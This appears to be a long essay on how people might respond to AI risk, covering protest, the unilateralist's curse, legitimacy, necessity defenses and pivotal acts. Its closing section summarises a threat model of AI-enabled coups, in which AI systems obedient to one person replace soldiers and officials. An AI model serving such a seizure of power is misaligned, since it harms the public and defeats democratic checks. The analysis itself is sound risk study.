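The comparison doesn't prove that choosing nonviolence doubled the odds of success, since people may turn to violence where success is already less likely. Peaceful campaigns have also succeeded less often recently. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones.

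Both kinds of campaign would be harder against AI than in these cases. Each of the earlier campaigns had one government or occupier to defeat, while a ban on AGI has to hold in several countries, some of which suppress protest. The earlier campaigns also depended on more participants than opponents of AI have. Stop AI brought about 20 people to City Hall. Chenoweth has suggested as a rule of thumb that campaigns rarely fail once 3.5 percent of the population actively takes part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people.

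The way peaceful campaigns win may apply to AI better than their success rates do. A government falls when soldiers stop obeying it, and an AI company similarly depends on a small number of hard-to-replace researchers. If many of them refused to work on AGI, they could slow it more than any blockade, without breaking the law. Some have already resigned in protest, and others might follow if they thought the protesters had a point. They are much less likely to listen if they fear being attacked.

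## The unilateralist's curse and whether it applies

Many people fear AI, but very few of them have founded an AI company, sabotaged one or thrown a firebomb. The few who act alone judge their action more favorably than the others do, which is a reason to doubt their judgment even if they are intelligent and mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg made this argument mathematically in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

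"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had hardly any wild rabbits, though many people could have released them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Other landowners' restraint made no difference, because it took only one person to release them.

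### How the curse arises

Suppose that N people can each take some action, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Let V be the good it would do minus the harm. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it and acts if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and the errors are independent.

A person refrains if their error is below −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is below x. One person then refrains with probability F(−V), and all N refrain with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that somebody acts is

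1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, a person acts wrongly only by overestimating the action's value by more than one standard deviation. Someone deciding alone does this with probability 0.159. The chance that at least one person does it is about 0.50 in a group of four, 0.58 in a group of five, and 0.97 in a group of twenty.

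Nobody in this model is selfish or biased toward acting. The average of many independent estimates tends to be accurate, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and it tends to be further above the truth when more people are estimating.

If the action is beneficial, the same arrangement works very well, because somebody will almost certainly take it. The trouble then comes from the opposite arrangement, in which everyone has to agree. One person who underestimates the action can block it, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. The formula gives these results for five people:

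| Who decides? | Chance that a harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial action (V = 1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person, chosen arbitrarily | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

### How much more cautious to be

The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Whoever most overestimates a painting's value tends to win it and pay too much, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, a person who could act alone can hold off unless they estimate that the benefits of acting exceed the harms by some margin.

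Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin by assuming that V also follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad actions are equally common. If two people can act, each should act only if their estimate of V is above 0.54. If four can, the margin rises to 1.

The 0.54 threshold comes from asking when a person's decision makes a difference. Under these assumptions, someone with an estimate of 0.54 who knew nothing about the other person should expect V to be about half that, or 0.27. But their decision matters only if the other person isn't going to act, which means the other person's estimate is below 0.54. That is evidence that V is lower, and it is just enough to reduce the expected value from 0.27 to zero.

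This caution has little downside. If four people could each take a harmful action (V = −1), the threshold of 1 lowers the chance that at least one of them acts from 50 percent to about 9 percent. For a beneficial action (V = 1), the chance falls only from 99.9 percent to about 94 percent.

The threshold would be lower if most of the available actions were beneficial, and a defender of unilateral action on AI can argue that they are. If humanity has only a 3 percent chance of survival, an attempt to save it can lower that chance by at most 3 percentage points but could raise it by as much as 97. However, the 3 percent is also an estimate, and a group can overestimate the value of an attempt by being too pessimistic about humanity's chances without it, as well as by being too optimistic about the plan. In the pessimistic case of the earlier survival model, humanity had a 28 percent chance of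 survival, and an attempt that damaged institutions lowered it slightly. A group that wrongly put that chance at 3 percent would expect an attempt with the same odds of success and disaster to more than double it. The groups that act will therefore tend to be those that most overestimate themselves or most underestimate humanity's chances without them.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who care about the common good and could each take or block an action alone. Under this principle, such people should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply.

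The most obvious remedy is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a post about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, gives an example of ten organizations that each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful campaign would help. If each decides alone, the chance that none of them launches it is only 35 percent. If critics inside and outside each organization cut its error rate to 3 percent, that chance rises to 74 percent. But people may still disagree after talking, and sometimes they can't safely talk. For example, scientists who have found a way to make a virus more dangerous can't ask everyone whether to publish it without revealing that the method exists.

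People who can't consult each other can still adjust their beliefs. Each can ask what the action would be worth if they turned out to be the only one in favor of it. The threshold of 0.54 comes from this kind of reasoning. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), describes a simpler case in which each person sees a green light if the action seems good and a red one if it seems bad, and the lights are right 75 percent of the time. If many people can act, they do better by acting on a green light only some of the time. For example, if good and bad actions are equally common and equally important, five people should each act on a green light about 43 percent of the time. This raises the expected benefit by about 80 percent over always acting on it. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, as Bostrom and colleagues admit,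 because they would need to know how many others could act and how often each is wrong.

The remaining approach lets people keep their own opinion as long as they defer to the group in what they do. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias toward acting, though nobody would adopt it. They suggest three more plausible rules:

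1. Defer to existing laws and customs, if the curse would disappear if everyone did so.
2. Promote a majority vote among those able to act, and accept the result.
3. If no vote is possible, act only if you judge that a majority would have voted for it.

Scientists have occasionally restrained themselves in this way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, although any of the laboratories could have carried on alone.

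### Do people working on AI share an aim?

The principle of conformity is meant for people who want the same thing. That fairly describes the people who argue about pivotal acts, since Yudkowsky, Christiano, Critch and Wentworth all want humanity to survive but disagree about how. It is much less true of AI developers, many of whom also want profit, fame or an advantage for their country.

Selfish motives make harmful action more likely. Suppose five developers are considering a step worth −1 to the world, and each also expects a private gain worth 1. The step then looks worthwhile to any developer who overestimates its value at all, which happens half the time. The private gain raises the chance that at least one of them takes the step from 58 percent to 97 percent.

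But the proposed remedies also become less reliable. *Digital minds advocacy* points out that methods for pooling opinions may not help when people make others worse off and don't share their goals. If a company learned that all its rivals considered AGI too dangerous to build, it might see an opportunity to win. Restraining such a company takes laws or contracts, not just a better understanding of the curse.

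### Shared arguments and shared mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. People who expect an AI catastrophe have often read the same few authors and discussed them with the same friends. If Yudkowsky is wrong about how hard alignment is, thousands of his readers may be wrong for the same reason. AI executives may share errors too, because they meet the same investors and have a similar interest in believing their products are safe.

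Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting a weaker remedy. If half the variance of each person's error in the earlier five-person example comes from a shared source, the chance that somebody takes the harmful action alone falls from 58 percent to about 41 percent, because people who make similar mistakes provide fewer separate opportunities for error. However, the chance that a majority votes for the action rises from 3 percent to about 11 percent. If their errors were identical, both figures would be 16 percent and voting would not reduce the risk.

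A reader of *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an example of a misleading majority. Suppose 90 percent of a population takes its opinions from one guru, while the other 10 percent follow many different gurus and all agree that the majority's guru is wrong. His views have majority support, but the minority's agreement may be better evidence. The reader worried that people who invoke the curse will discourage the disagreement a group needs to judge well collectively.

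A group considering drastic action on AI therefore learns little by consulting people who came to fear AI through the same books. It would learn more from people who accept the danger but have a different background, such as arms control experts. Their support for the plan would count for much more than another hundred signatures from the same online forum.

### How many people could act?

The number of people or groups able to act alone depends on the form of action. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that only well-resourced states in control of AI companies, data centers and chip factories could build the first superintelligence, which suggests that only the United States with its allies, and perhaps China, could do it. A firebombing, by contrast, requires almost no resources. If a million people were desperate about AI and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of deciding that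 violence would help, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would decide that.

The curse can arise even if very few people could act. In the model, the chance that somebody takes the harmful action rises from 16 percent with one person to 29 percent with two. The curse may also apply to a developer so far ahead of its rivals that only it can perform a pivotal act. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judged an action harmful may have stopped developing the ability to take it, so a company that spent years preparing for a pivotal act may be the only one able to perform it partly because others considered the idea and rejected it. This weakens an objection the developer might make, that its rivals' inaction is no evidence against the act because they couldn't have performed it.

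The company's size doesn't help much either, because people choose where to work. If a thousand employees joined because they agreed with the founders, their support is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. Requiring a second, independent supporter would be a more effective check. If two of the ten organizations in the earlier example had to support the harmful campaign before it could launch, the chance of a launch would fall from 65 percent to 26 percent. Some risk would remain, because two groups can make the same mistake.

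*Digital minds advocacy* argues that whoever acts first has probably acted earlier than most others would have, and perhaps too early. The people who act may also be the worst at carrying out the plan, because those who make more mistakes judging a plan are likely to make more carrying it out. In the original model, the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it, so the model may understate the danger.

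Some experimental evidence suggests that people succumb to the curse. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors and judges. Participants had the same goal but different information, and any one of them could trigger a risky event. They typically triggered it too often, acting when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative even though others might know more.

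Lewis and colleagues also found that people avoid being solely responsible for a bad outcome. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this reluctance reduced their tendency to act too often. That is encouraging, because only a few developers are close to AGI. But a developer who thinks a rival will build AGI anyway may not feel solely responsible for the result. Altman argued in 2015 for building AI before Google did, and that reasoning could remove the reluctance that helped in the experiments.

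### Building AGI and blocking a treaty

Critics usually invoke the curse against people who want to stop AI by drastic means, but it also applies to AI developers. One optimistic developer can build AGI even if most experts think it too dangerous, and experts differ widely about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite data in which between 38 and 51 percent of over 2,700 researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 10 percent or more, so a large share put it lower. People who start AI companies are likely to be among the more optimistic, or to be unusually confident that they can manage the risk.

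The same problem applies to releasing a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how one company can withhold a model for safety reasons while another releases a similar or more capable one with few constraints. The first company's caution achieves little if the second publishes its model's weights, which nobody can then recall (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

A defender of pivotal acts can use this to argue for intervening. If reckless developers are already acting without anyone's consent, a group that stops them would be correcting the curse. This is partly right, but many people could try to stop the developers, and the one who tries will again tend to be the one who most overestimates the plan. Bostrom and colleagues warn that disagreeing parties may end up in a harmful tug-of-war. If one group uses AI to destroy a rival's computers and the rival retaliates, the world suffers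 from two unilateral decisions. Shutting down every other project would also be a form of spoiling, since one group would veto what all the others want to do.

A treaty can fail because governments are too cautious about agreeing. The draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team depends on both the United States and China. Suppose such a treaty had a value of 1, and each government signed only if its own estimate was above zero. Each would have a 15.9 percent chance of refusing, so the chance that at least one refused would be 29 percent. The remedy reverses the earlier one. Each government should sign unless its estimate is below −0.54, which would reduce the chance of losing the treaty to about 12 percent.

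Governments care about their own countries as well as the common good, so this calculation leaves out much of the problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a news report from September 2026 that President Trump had downplayed calls for a slowdown. If he is wrong, the reason may be political rather than random error. Still, the comparison suggests that people drafting a treaty should give as few countries as possible the power to block it. If five countries had to approve the treaty and used a threshold of zero, the chance of losing it would be 58 percent. A refusal is at least easier to reverse than a launch, because a government that declines to sign this year can sign the next, if there is time.

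The spoiling case also matters for secrecy. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, points out that a group suffers from the same kind of error if any one member can veto an initiative on its behalf. If a research institute lets any of five reviewers stop a paper because it might help someone build dangerous AI, the most worried reviewer decides whether it is published. A majority vote would block fewer useful papers but let through more dangerous ones, so a veto may still be sensible if publishing one dangerous paper would do far more harm than withholding several useful ones.

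### Ellsberg and other people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might seem to favor unilateral action, since much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. The 2013 version of the paper also considers Galileo, who by the principle of conformity might have had to obey the Catholic Church and stop arguing that the Earth moves. Bostrom and colleagues call this implication embarrassing for their argument.

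"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies to the objection that unilateral action has often turned out well. People may remember its successes better than its failures. Those whose judgment should have counted in Ellsberg's case may have included outsiders, such as the American public, many of whom would have wanted to read the Pentagon Papers. Past societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. Finally, humanity may have been lucky. If the separate gambles on science and invention amounted to a single bet on progress, the bet's success doesn't show that it was wise.

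These replies have different implications for the future. If people who acted alone were merely lucky, others should adopt the principle of conformity now. If they were useful because everyone else was too timid, the case for adopting it depends on whether people are still too timid. In AI, that varies by action. The threat of jail still strongly discourages drastic protest, such as chaining OpenAI's doors, but people who want to build AGI can raise billions of dollars, which is a large reward for ignoring others' doubts. Developers therefore need the principle more urgently than protesters do.

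*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further than Bostrom and colleagues' concession, arguing that in most areas unilateral action does far more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost promotions and prison, and that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. Instead, it argues, anyone who wants to prevent an action should explain the specific harm it would do.

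The post is right that merely invoking the curse is a poor argument against a particular plan. But several of its examples don't fit the model, which assumes that people share an aim and may misjudge how to achieve it. Slaveholders and Nazis did not share Tubman's and Schindler's aims, so their opposition was no evidence that the rescues were harmful. One commenter makes a similar point about Ellsberg, noting that many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Semmelweis did have colleagues who shared his aim of keeping patients alive, but he could compare deaths before and after doctors began washing their hands, and they could have stopped if it hadn't worked.

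The commenters also disputed whether the past is a good guide to technologies that can do permanent damage worldwide. One wrote that if the machine gun's inventor had not invented it, somebody else would have slightly later, whereas nobody would be left to recover from an invention that ended humanity. Another replied that every age could have claimed to be different. That reply is a fair warning against alarmism, but the historical record could never include a unilateral action that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it down.

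### Deferring to institutions that are failing

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, accepts the theory of the curse but objects to how broadly people might apply it. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he argues that institutions often keep the curse under control without anyone having to think about it. A scientist who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs overestimate their ideas, but society benefits from letting them try. Countries negotiate at length before doing something with global effects, and share information along the way.

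Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he says future AI is all three. His examples include leaded gasoline, which came into use in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to catch dangerous pollution. Since nobody else was going to catch the mistake, he argues, the designer should have taken much more care. People who justify unilateral action by civilizational inadequacy draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same premise. If institutions fail to stop dangerous AI projects, they will probably also fail to stop a misguided attempt to save the world. A group that believes this has to supply the caution that a working institution would have provided.

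The group can still ask why it should defer to institutions that it expects to fail. Bostrom and colleagues' first rule applies only if universal deference would remove the curse, and they acknowledge that it can favor biased procedures. Following national law doesn't solve the problem internationally, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. If one government permits a dangerous training run that every other government would forbid, obeying that government's law won't prevent the run.

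But institutions that fail at one task may be adequate at another. A government that can't regulate AI may still have good laws against arson, so someone who wants to break such a law because AI policy is inadequate needs a separate argument that the law is wrong in this case. Hardly any laws restrict a company that wants to build AGI, so obeying the law does little to correct the company's optimism, and it needs some other way to test whether that optimism is justified.

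### Imagining the vote

Bostrom and colleagues' third rule provides such a test, because an imagined vote doesn't require a functioning institution. The result depends heavily on who votes. If only those able to build AGI could vote, most would probably approve of building it, since people who thought it a bad idea have tended to choose other work. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that such a vote would be skewed. They consider including everyone competent to judge, or everyone affected, who may also have a moral claim to be heard, but they leave the question open. They also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, because it seems unfair to influence a decision that you won't accept.

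A pivotal act would get little support from almost any group of voters. The developers it would shut down would vote against it, though partly from self-interest. The eight DeepMind alignment researchers mostly saw no need for one, and Yudkowsky himself expects public outrage. Roussel and colleagues say that median estimates of the chance of extinction among experts more widely are often around 5 percent. If that is correct, an attempt with a 5 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of disaster would lower humanity's chance of survival from 95 percent to about 93.4 percent, even if it did no damage to institutions.

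Leaking evidence that a company has hidden a serious danger would probably get much more support in a vote. The executives might vote against it, but outsiders would have an obvious interest in knowing. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would get less support, because outsiders would bear the risk. A violent attack would lose almost any vote, including one among people who campaign against AI.

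A group that expects to lose the vote may reply that people would agree if they understood the danger. That is reasonable if the group has evidence that nobody else has seen. The 2013 paper suggests that a few scientists with a dangerous secret could imagine how others would vote if they knew it too. But most of the case for AI catastrophe is public. Many researchers have read "AGI Ruin" and still reject drastic action, so ignorance can't explain all the opposition. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that people tend to overestimate how much others share their views. A group could reduce this error by asking several informed critics how they would vote before committing to a plan.

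The rule can do serious harm if the majority is wrong. Suppose the most pessimistic researchers are right about AI and a small group could prevent the catastrophe they predict. If the group defers to the majority in the imagined vote, everyone dies. Defenders of unilateral action can fairly ask why anyone should accept such a rule.

A group has to choose a rule for acting before it knows whether it is right. A rule that lets a group act whenever it feels certain would also let mistaken groups act, since they can feel just as certain. The model's threshold is a compromise that lets people act alone if their evidence is strong enough. Under the paper's assumptions, if four people could act, each would need an estimate a full standard deviation above zero to do so. A group that has only interpreted public arguments more pessimistically than other experts should doubt that it has met that standard.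 A group that has discovered a specific flaw in a system about to be released has a better claim, but it should usually first show the evidence to the people who could stop the release.

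## Who has the right to decide, and who holds power afterwards

Suppose a group believes, correctly and on strong evidence, that AI is about to cause a catastrophe, that governments will not stop it, and that the group's own plan would work. People could still object that nobody gave the group the right to decide for them, and ask what it will do with its power once the danger has passed.

### Being right and having the right

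"Legitimacy" can mean that people believe a government has the right to rule, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber. Philosophers usually mean that the government really has that right, whatever people believe. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that people have a reason to follow a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to interfere, even when they think a particular rule is bad. Someone who joined a club and agreed to its rules has a reason of this kind.

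A group that is merely correct gives nobody a reason to obey it. It can show people its evidence, and those who find it convincing may cooperate, but the others owe it nothing. The philosopher John Simmons draws a similar distinction about states. He thinks having states is justified if people are better off with one than without, but a particular state has the right to be obeyed only if its citizens have actually consented to it. Similarly, a pivotal act could be justified without giving the people who performed it any right to issue orders afterwards.

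A group that carried out a pivotal act would have to enforce its ban for years, much longer than a rescue takes, because people would rebuild what the act destroyed. To enforce the ban for that long, the group would need a right to rule.

### Consent, procedure and results

John Locke thought political power was legitimate only if the people subject to it had consented. He accepted tacit consent, which some philosophers think people give by continuing to live in a country. A group whose decision applies to the whole planet can't claim this kind of consent, because nobody can refuse by moving away.

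The group could appeal to hypothetical consent instead. Immanuel Kant judged a law by whether everyone could have agreed to it, not whether they had. The philosopher David Estlund argues that under certain conditions a refusal of authority is invalid, so the authority can be justified without actual consent. A defender of pivotal acts might say that people who understood the danger would agree to be saved, and that a refusal would not count. Most people probably would agree, but they could still reasonably disagree about who should save them, how, and what should happen afterwards. Simmons objects that hypothetical consent shows at most that an arrangement is justified.

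Few governments meet Locke's standard either. David Hume pointed out that almost all states began in violence, so the group could fairly ask why it should have to meet a standard that most governments don't.

Fair procedure gives a better reason to treat a democratic government differently. In a tradition that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a decision is legitimate only if everyone concerned could take part in making it on equal terms. A law can meet this standard and still be a mistake. The philosopher Philip Pettit adds that a state can be illegitimate because of how it imposes an order, even if the order is just. By this standard, a secret pivotal act is illegitimate however well it turns out, and so is a company's private decision to train a model that might kill everyone. A blockade is easier to defend, because the protesters don't bind anyone for long and can say they want to give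 the public a part in a decision that the company has made without it.

A group that saves everyone without asking would have its strongest claim to rule under a theory that bases legitimacy on results. Thomas Hobbes came close to such a theory. He thought that people who promise to obey a threatening power create a legitimate sovereign, just as if they had chosen one freely, as long as the sovereign protects them. His view would legitimize a group that ended the danger from AI and then demanded obedience. Few philosophers now accept it in this form, because it would also legitimize any conqueror who kept the peace. Bernard Williams agreed that a state must first provide security, but thought it must also justify how it does so.

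Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Everyone has reason to avoid extinction, so a group that knew how to prevent it might have legitimate authority over what people do with AI chips. It would have no such authority over their taxes or elections unless it also knew better than they did about those.

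### Who can decide for the world?

No existing procedure lets everybody on Earth take part in a decision about AI. The philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane looked for a standard that global institutions such as the World Trade Organization could realistically meet. They considered it unrealistic to expect such institutions to be as democratic as states. But they also thought the consent of states was not enough, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens.

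*The politics of legitimacy* (2010) summarizes a standard for legitimate institutions that includes the ongoing consent of democratic states and respect for basic human rights. Outsiders must also be able to monitor the institution and revise its goals and procedures. A group that acts in secret fails on consent and monitoring, whatever it achieves. A treaty like the one MIRI's technical governance team drafted could meet this standard, but a deal between only Washington and Beijing would not. China's signature would make the treaty far more effective, but the treaty's legitimacy would depend on the continuing agreement of democracies, including those with no advanced AI companies.

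Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sets a lower standard, arguing that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of their results, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. But he is defending law, and he thinks people can reliably identify which ways of making and applying it meet his standard. They could hardly do so for a group that acts once, in secret, and has no record to examine.

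Buchanan and Keohane also argue that demanding perfect justice from institutions is self-defeating, because people need working institutions to make progress toward justice. They say critics of a legitimate but flawed institution should try to reform it. This is a problem for the argument from civilizational inadequacy, because a government can handle AI badly and still have the right to decide. Perhaps it loses that right if it can't protect its citizens from extinction, as Hobbes's theory implies. Its citizens would then be free to disobey it, but they still wouldn't owe obedience to a group that acted unilaterally.

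People's beliefs about legitimacy also affect how easily a decision can be enforced. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that an arrangement coordinates people only while they accept it. If they come to see it as illegitimate, they resist it, get around it or withdraw. A group that imposed a ban on AI development without the public's trust would therefore face more people trying to build chips in secret than a trusted body would, and it would need harsher enforcement to get the same result.

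### Critch's change of wording

In the original version of *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch recommended giving outsiders evidence to support "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A reader complained that "legitimate" blurred several claims together. The reader's example was a COVID-19 test invented in 2020. Critics might say that it didn't work, that it had side effects, that the FDA hadn't approved it, or that the inventor's boss wouldn't allow it. Calling the test "not legitimate" would treat these objections as if each implied the others. The reader also associated the word with a global managerial class that used it against anything it disliked. The reader thought Critch's important point was that everyone else will notice and get angry if a private lab tries to stop them from building AI.

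Critch agreed, called this his favorite feedback on the post, and changed the phrase to "global regulatory efforts from a broader base of consensual actors". The complaint also helps in judging pivotal acts. Someone may call such an act illegitimate because it probably wouldn't work, it would hurt bystanders, other countries would retaliate, or nobody authorized it. Showing that the act would work answers only the first objection.

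Critch's new wording is clearer, but "consensual" describes the people who support a regulation, not necessarily those it restrains. A company that wants to keep training its models hasn't consented to a ban, and neither has a country that refuses to sign a treaty. Critch would still need to explain what gives the consenting majority the right to stop them.

### The emergency defense

The best defense of acting without that right is that emergencies suspend the usual rules. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a locked cabin, and few people would insist on finding the owner first. Courts recognize this in the defense of necessity. Its details vary, but defendants usually have to show that:

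1. the harm was imminent;
2. they had no lawful alternative;
3. they did less harm than they were trying to prevent;
4. they could reasonably expect their act to prevent it.

California, among other places, also requires that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The imminence condition exists partly because forecasts go wrong, and partly because people with time can ask someone else for help. A company might meet it after learning that a rival would release a catastrophic system tomorrow, but not during most of the years it spent preparing to shut its rivals down. The company's defenders can answer that the last chance to prevent a disaster sometimes comes long before the disaster. If a hiker will freeze at midnight but can reach the cabin only before dark, it would be absurd to make them wait. This is a good answer if it really is the last chance, but protesters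 at OpenAI's door would find it much harder than the hiker to show that any particular day was the last one when anyone could act.

Civilizational inadequacy matters most to the condition about lawful alternatives, which American courts tend to apply strictly. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court considered protesters who had splashed fake blood around a tax office because they opposed American aid to El Salvador. The court ruled that necessity could never excuse this kind of indirect protest, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to change a policy they oppose. It reasoned partly that protesters always have a lawful alternative, because Congress can change its mind. That seems too broad, since writing to a senator would not be much of an alternative if Congress clearly could not act before a catastrophe. But protesters would have to show that Congress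 can't act in time, not just that it is slow, and the evidence on AI doesn't establish that.

A blockade easily meets the condition of proportion, since a few hours' inconvenience is trivial compared with even a small reduction in the risk of extinction. A pivotal act meets it less clearly. Almost any harm is smaller than the death of everyone, but the act's risks count as well as its intended effects. With about eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance that the group causes the catastrophe amounts to an expected 160 million deaths, though many of those people might otherwise have died in a catastrophe that somebody else caused.

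The blockade is the least likely to succeed because it is too mild to prevent the harm, and the company's models keep training while the door is shut. A pivotal act is aimed directly at the danger, but one powerful enough to prevent the harm could also cause it. A group with a 5 percent chance of success also can't be as confident as the hiker, who can be fairly sure that the cabin will keep out the cold.

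California's extra condition is especially hard for AI companies to meet. A company that joined the race to AGI, and so encouraged its rivals to hurry, helped create the emergency it would cite. An outsider, such as a protester or a government official, has a better claim.

A company that performed a pivotal act would itself declare the emergency, choose the remedy and come out of it with more power than anybody else. An English court considered a similar problem in 1884, when it convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, who had killed and eaten their cabin boy to stay alive. The judges recognized how desperate the men had been, and the death sentences were soon reduced to six months in prison. But the court refused to accept necessity as a defense to murder, partly because it would let the person who benefits from the killing decide whether it was necessary.

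### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that an extreme threat can justify killing innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and much worse than an ordinary military defeat. He thought a Nazi victory would have been bad enough, so Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it was fighting almost alone and had no other way to strike back. Once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, Britain had other ways to win, and the justification lapsed. The bombing continued, and most of the German civilians it killed died after that point.

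Human extinction would be terrible enough to count. The questions of whether it is imminent and whether other means remain are the same as in the law of necessity. But Walzer doubted that individuals may attack innocent people even to save their own lives, and he reserved the exception for political communities and their leaders. That would exclude most of the groups in this debate. An AI company's customers and investors haven't chosen it to defend them, let alone everyone else. A government has a better claim, at least on behalf of its own citizens.

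Walzer also believed that leaders who kill innocent people in a supreme emergency are still guilty of a wrong, even if they had to do it. So anyone who uses this argument should expect to answer for their actions afterwards. But if a group had the power to overcome every government, nobody could put it on trial or vote it out as they could an ordinary official.

### From stopping rivals to ruling them

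A group that could stop every rival AI project would come close to having a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. It would need to find every large data center, disable each one against the host government's wishes, and survive the response of nuclear-armed states. With those abilities, it could also threaten the computers that run a country's banks, hospitals and armed forces, and so win almost any concession it wanted.

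A narrower capability would be less dangerous. The chip-disabling device that Wentworth suggested would give its makers little to bargain with once they released it, as long as they couldn't target anyone in particular. But somebody would have to update it as chip designs changed, and that person could decide whose chips survived.

The group might promise to use its power once and then give it up, but other people would have good reason to doubt even a sincere promise. Courts, voters, competitors and armies enforce most promises between powerful parties, and after a successful pivotal act none of them could force the group to keep its word. The people who made the promise might die, resign or lose an internal struggle. Those who remained could always find a reason to keep control a little longer, because the danger from AI would never fall to zero.

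If others doubt a group's promise not to dominate them, that doubt could cause harm before the group does anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war over AGI is especially plausible if the country about to build it can't credibly promise not to dominate its rivals.

OpenAI's founders faced this problem in 2017, while negotiating over a new for-profit company. Elon Musk wanted initial control, which he said would soon be diluted. On September 20, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want this, but Sutskever replied that the negotiations had shown how important control was to him. Sutskever feared that Musk would keep control as the company got closer to AGI, even if he currently intended to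 give it up. Musk had argued that the others could protect themselves by threatening to leave. Sutskever answered that this threat would stop working once the company was on track to build AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual.

Sutskever reminded Musk that they had founded OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared the head of DeepMind might create. He also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and how AGI related to his political goals. Musk ended the negotiations the same day.

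The emails come from a dispute over money and job titles in which each side had reasons to suspect the other. But these men knew one another well and had founded an organization to keep any one person from controlling AGI. If they couldn't trust each other's promises to share control, people in other countries have much less reason to trust a promise from a company they know only through its products.

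### How a few people could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought, explains why such promises might become even harder to enforce. It counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts might make those people unnecessary.

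The most direct way would be to replace them with AI systems that obey one person. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief's orders, and officials rushing the procurement might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. A chief executive might replace engineers with systems that follow any legal order, including orders that make a later coup possible. Strikes and refusals to obey would then have little effect.

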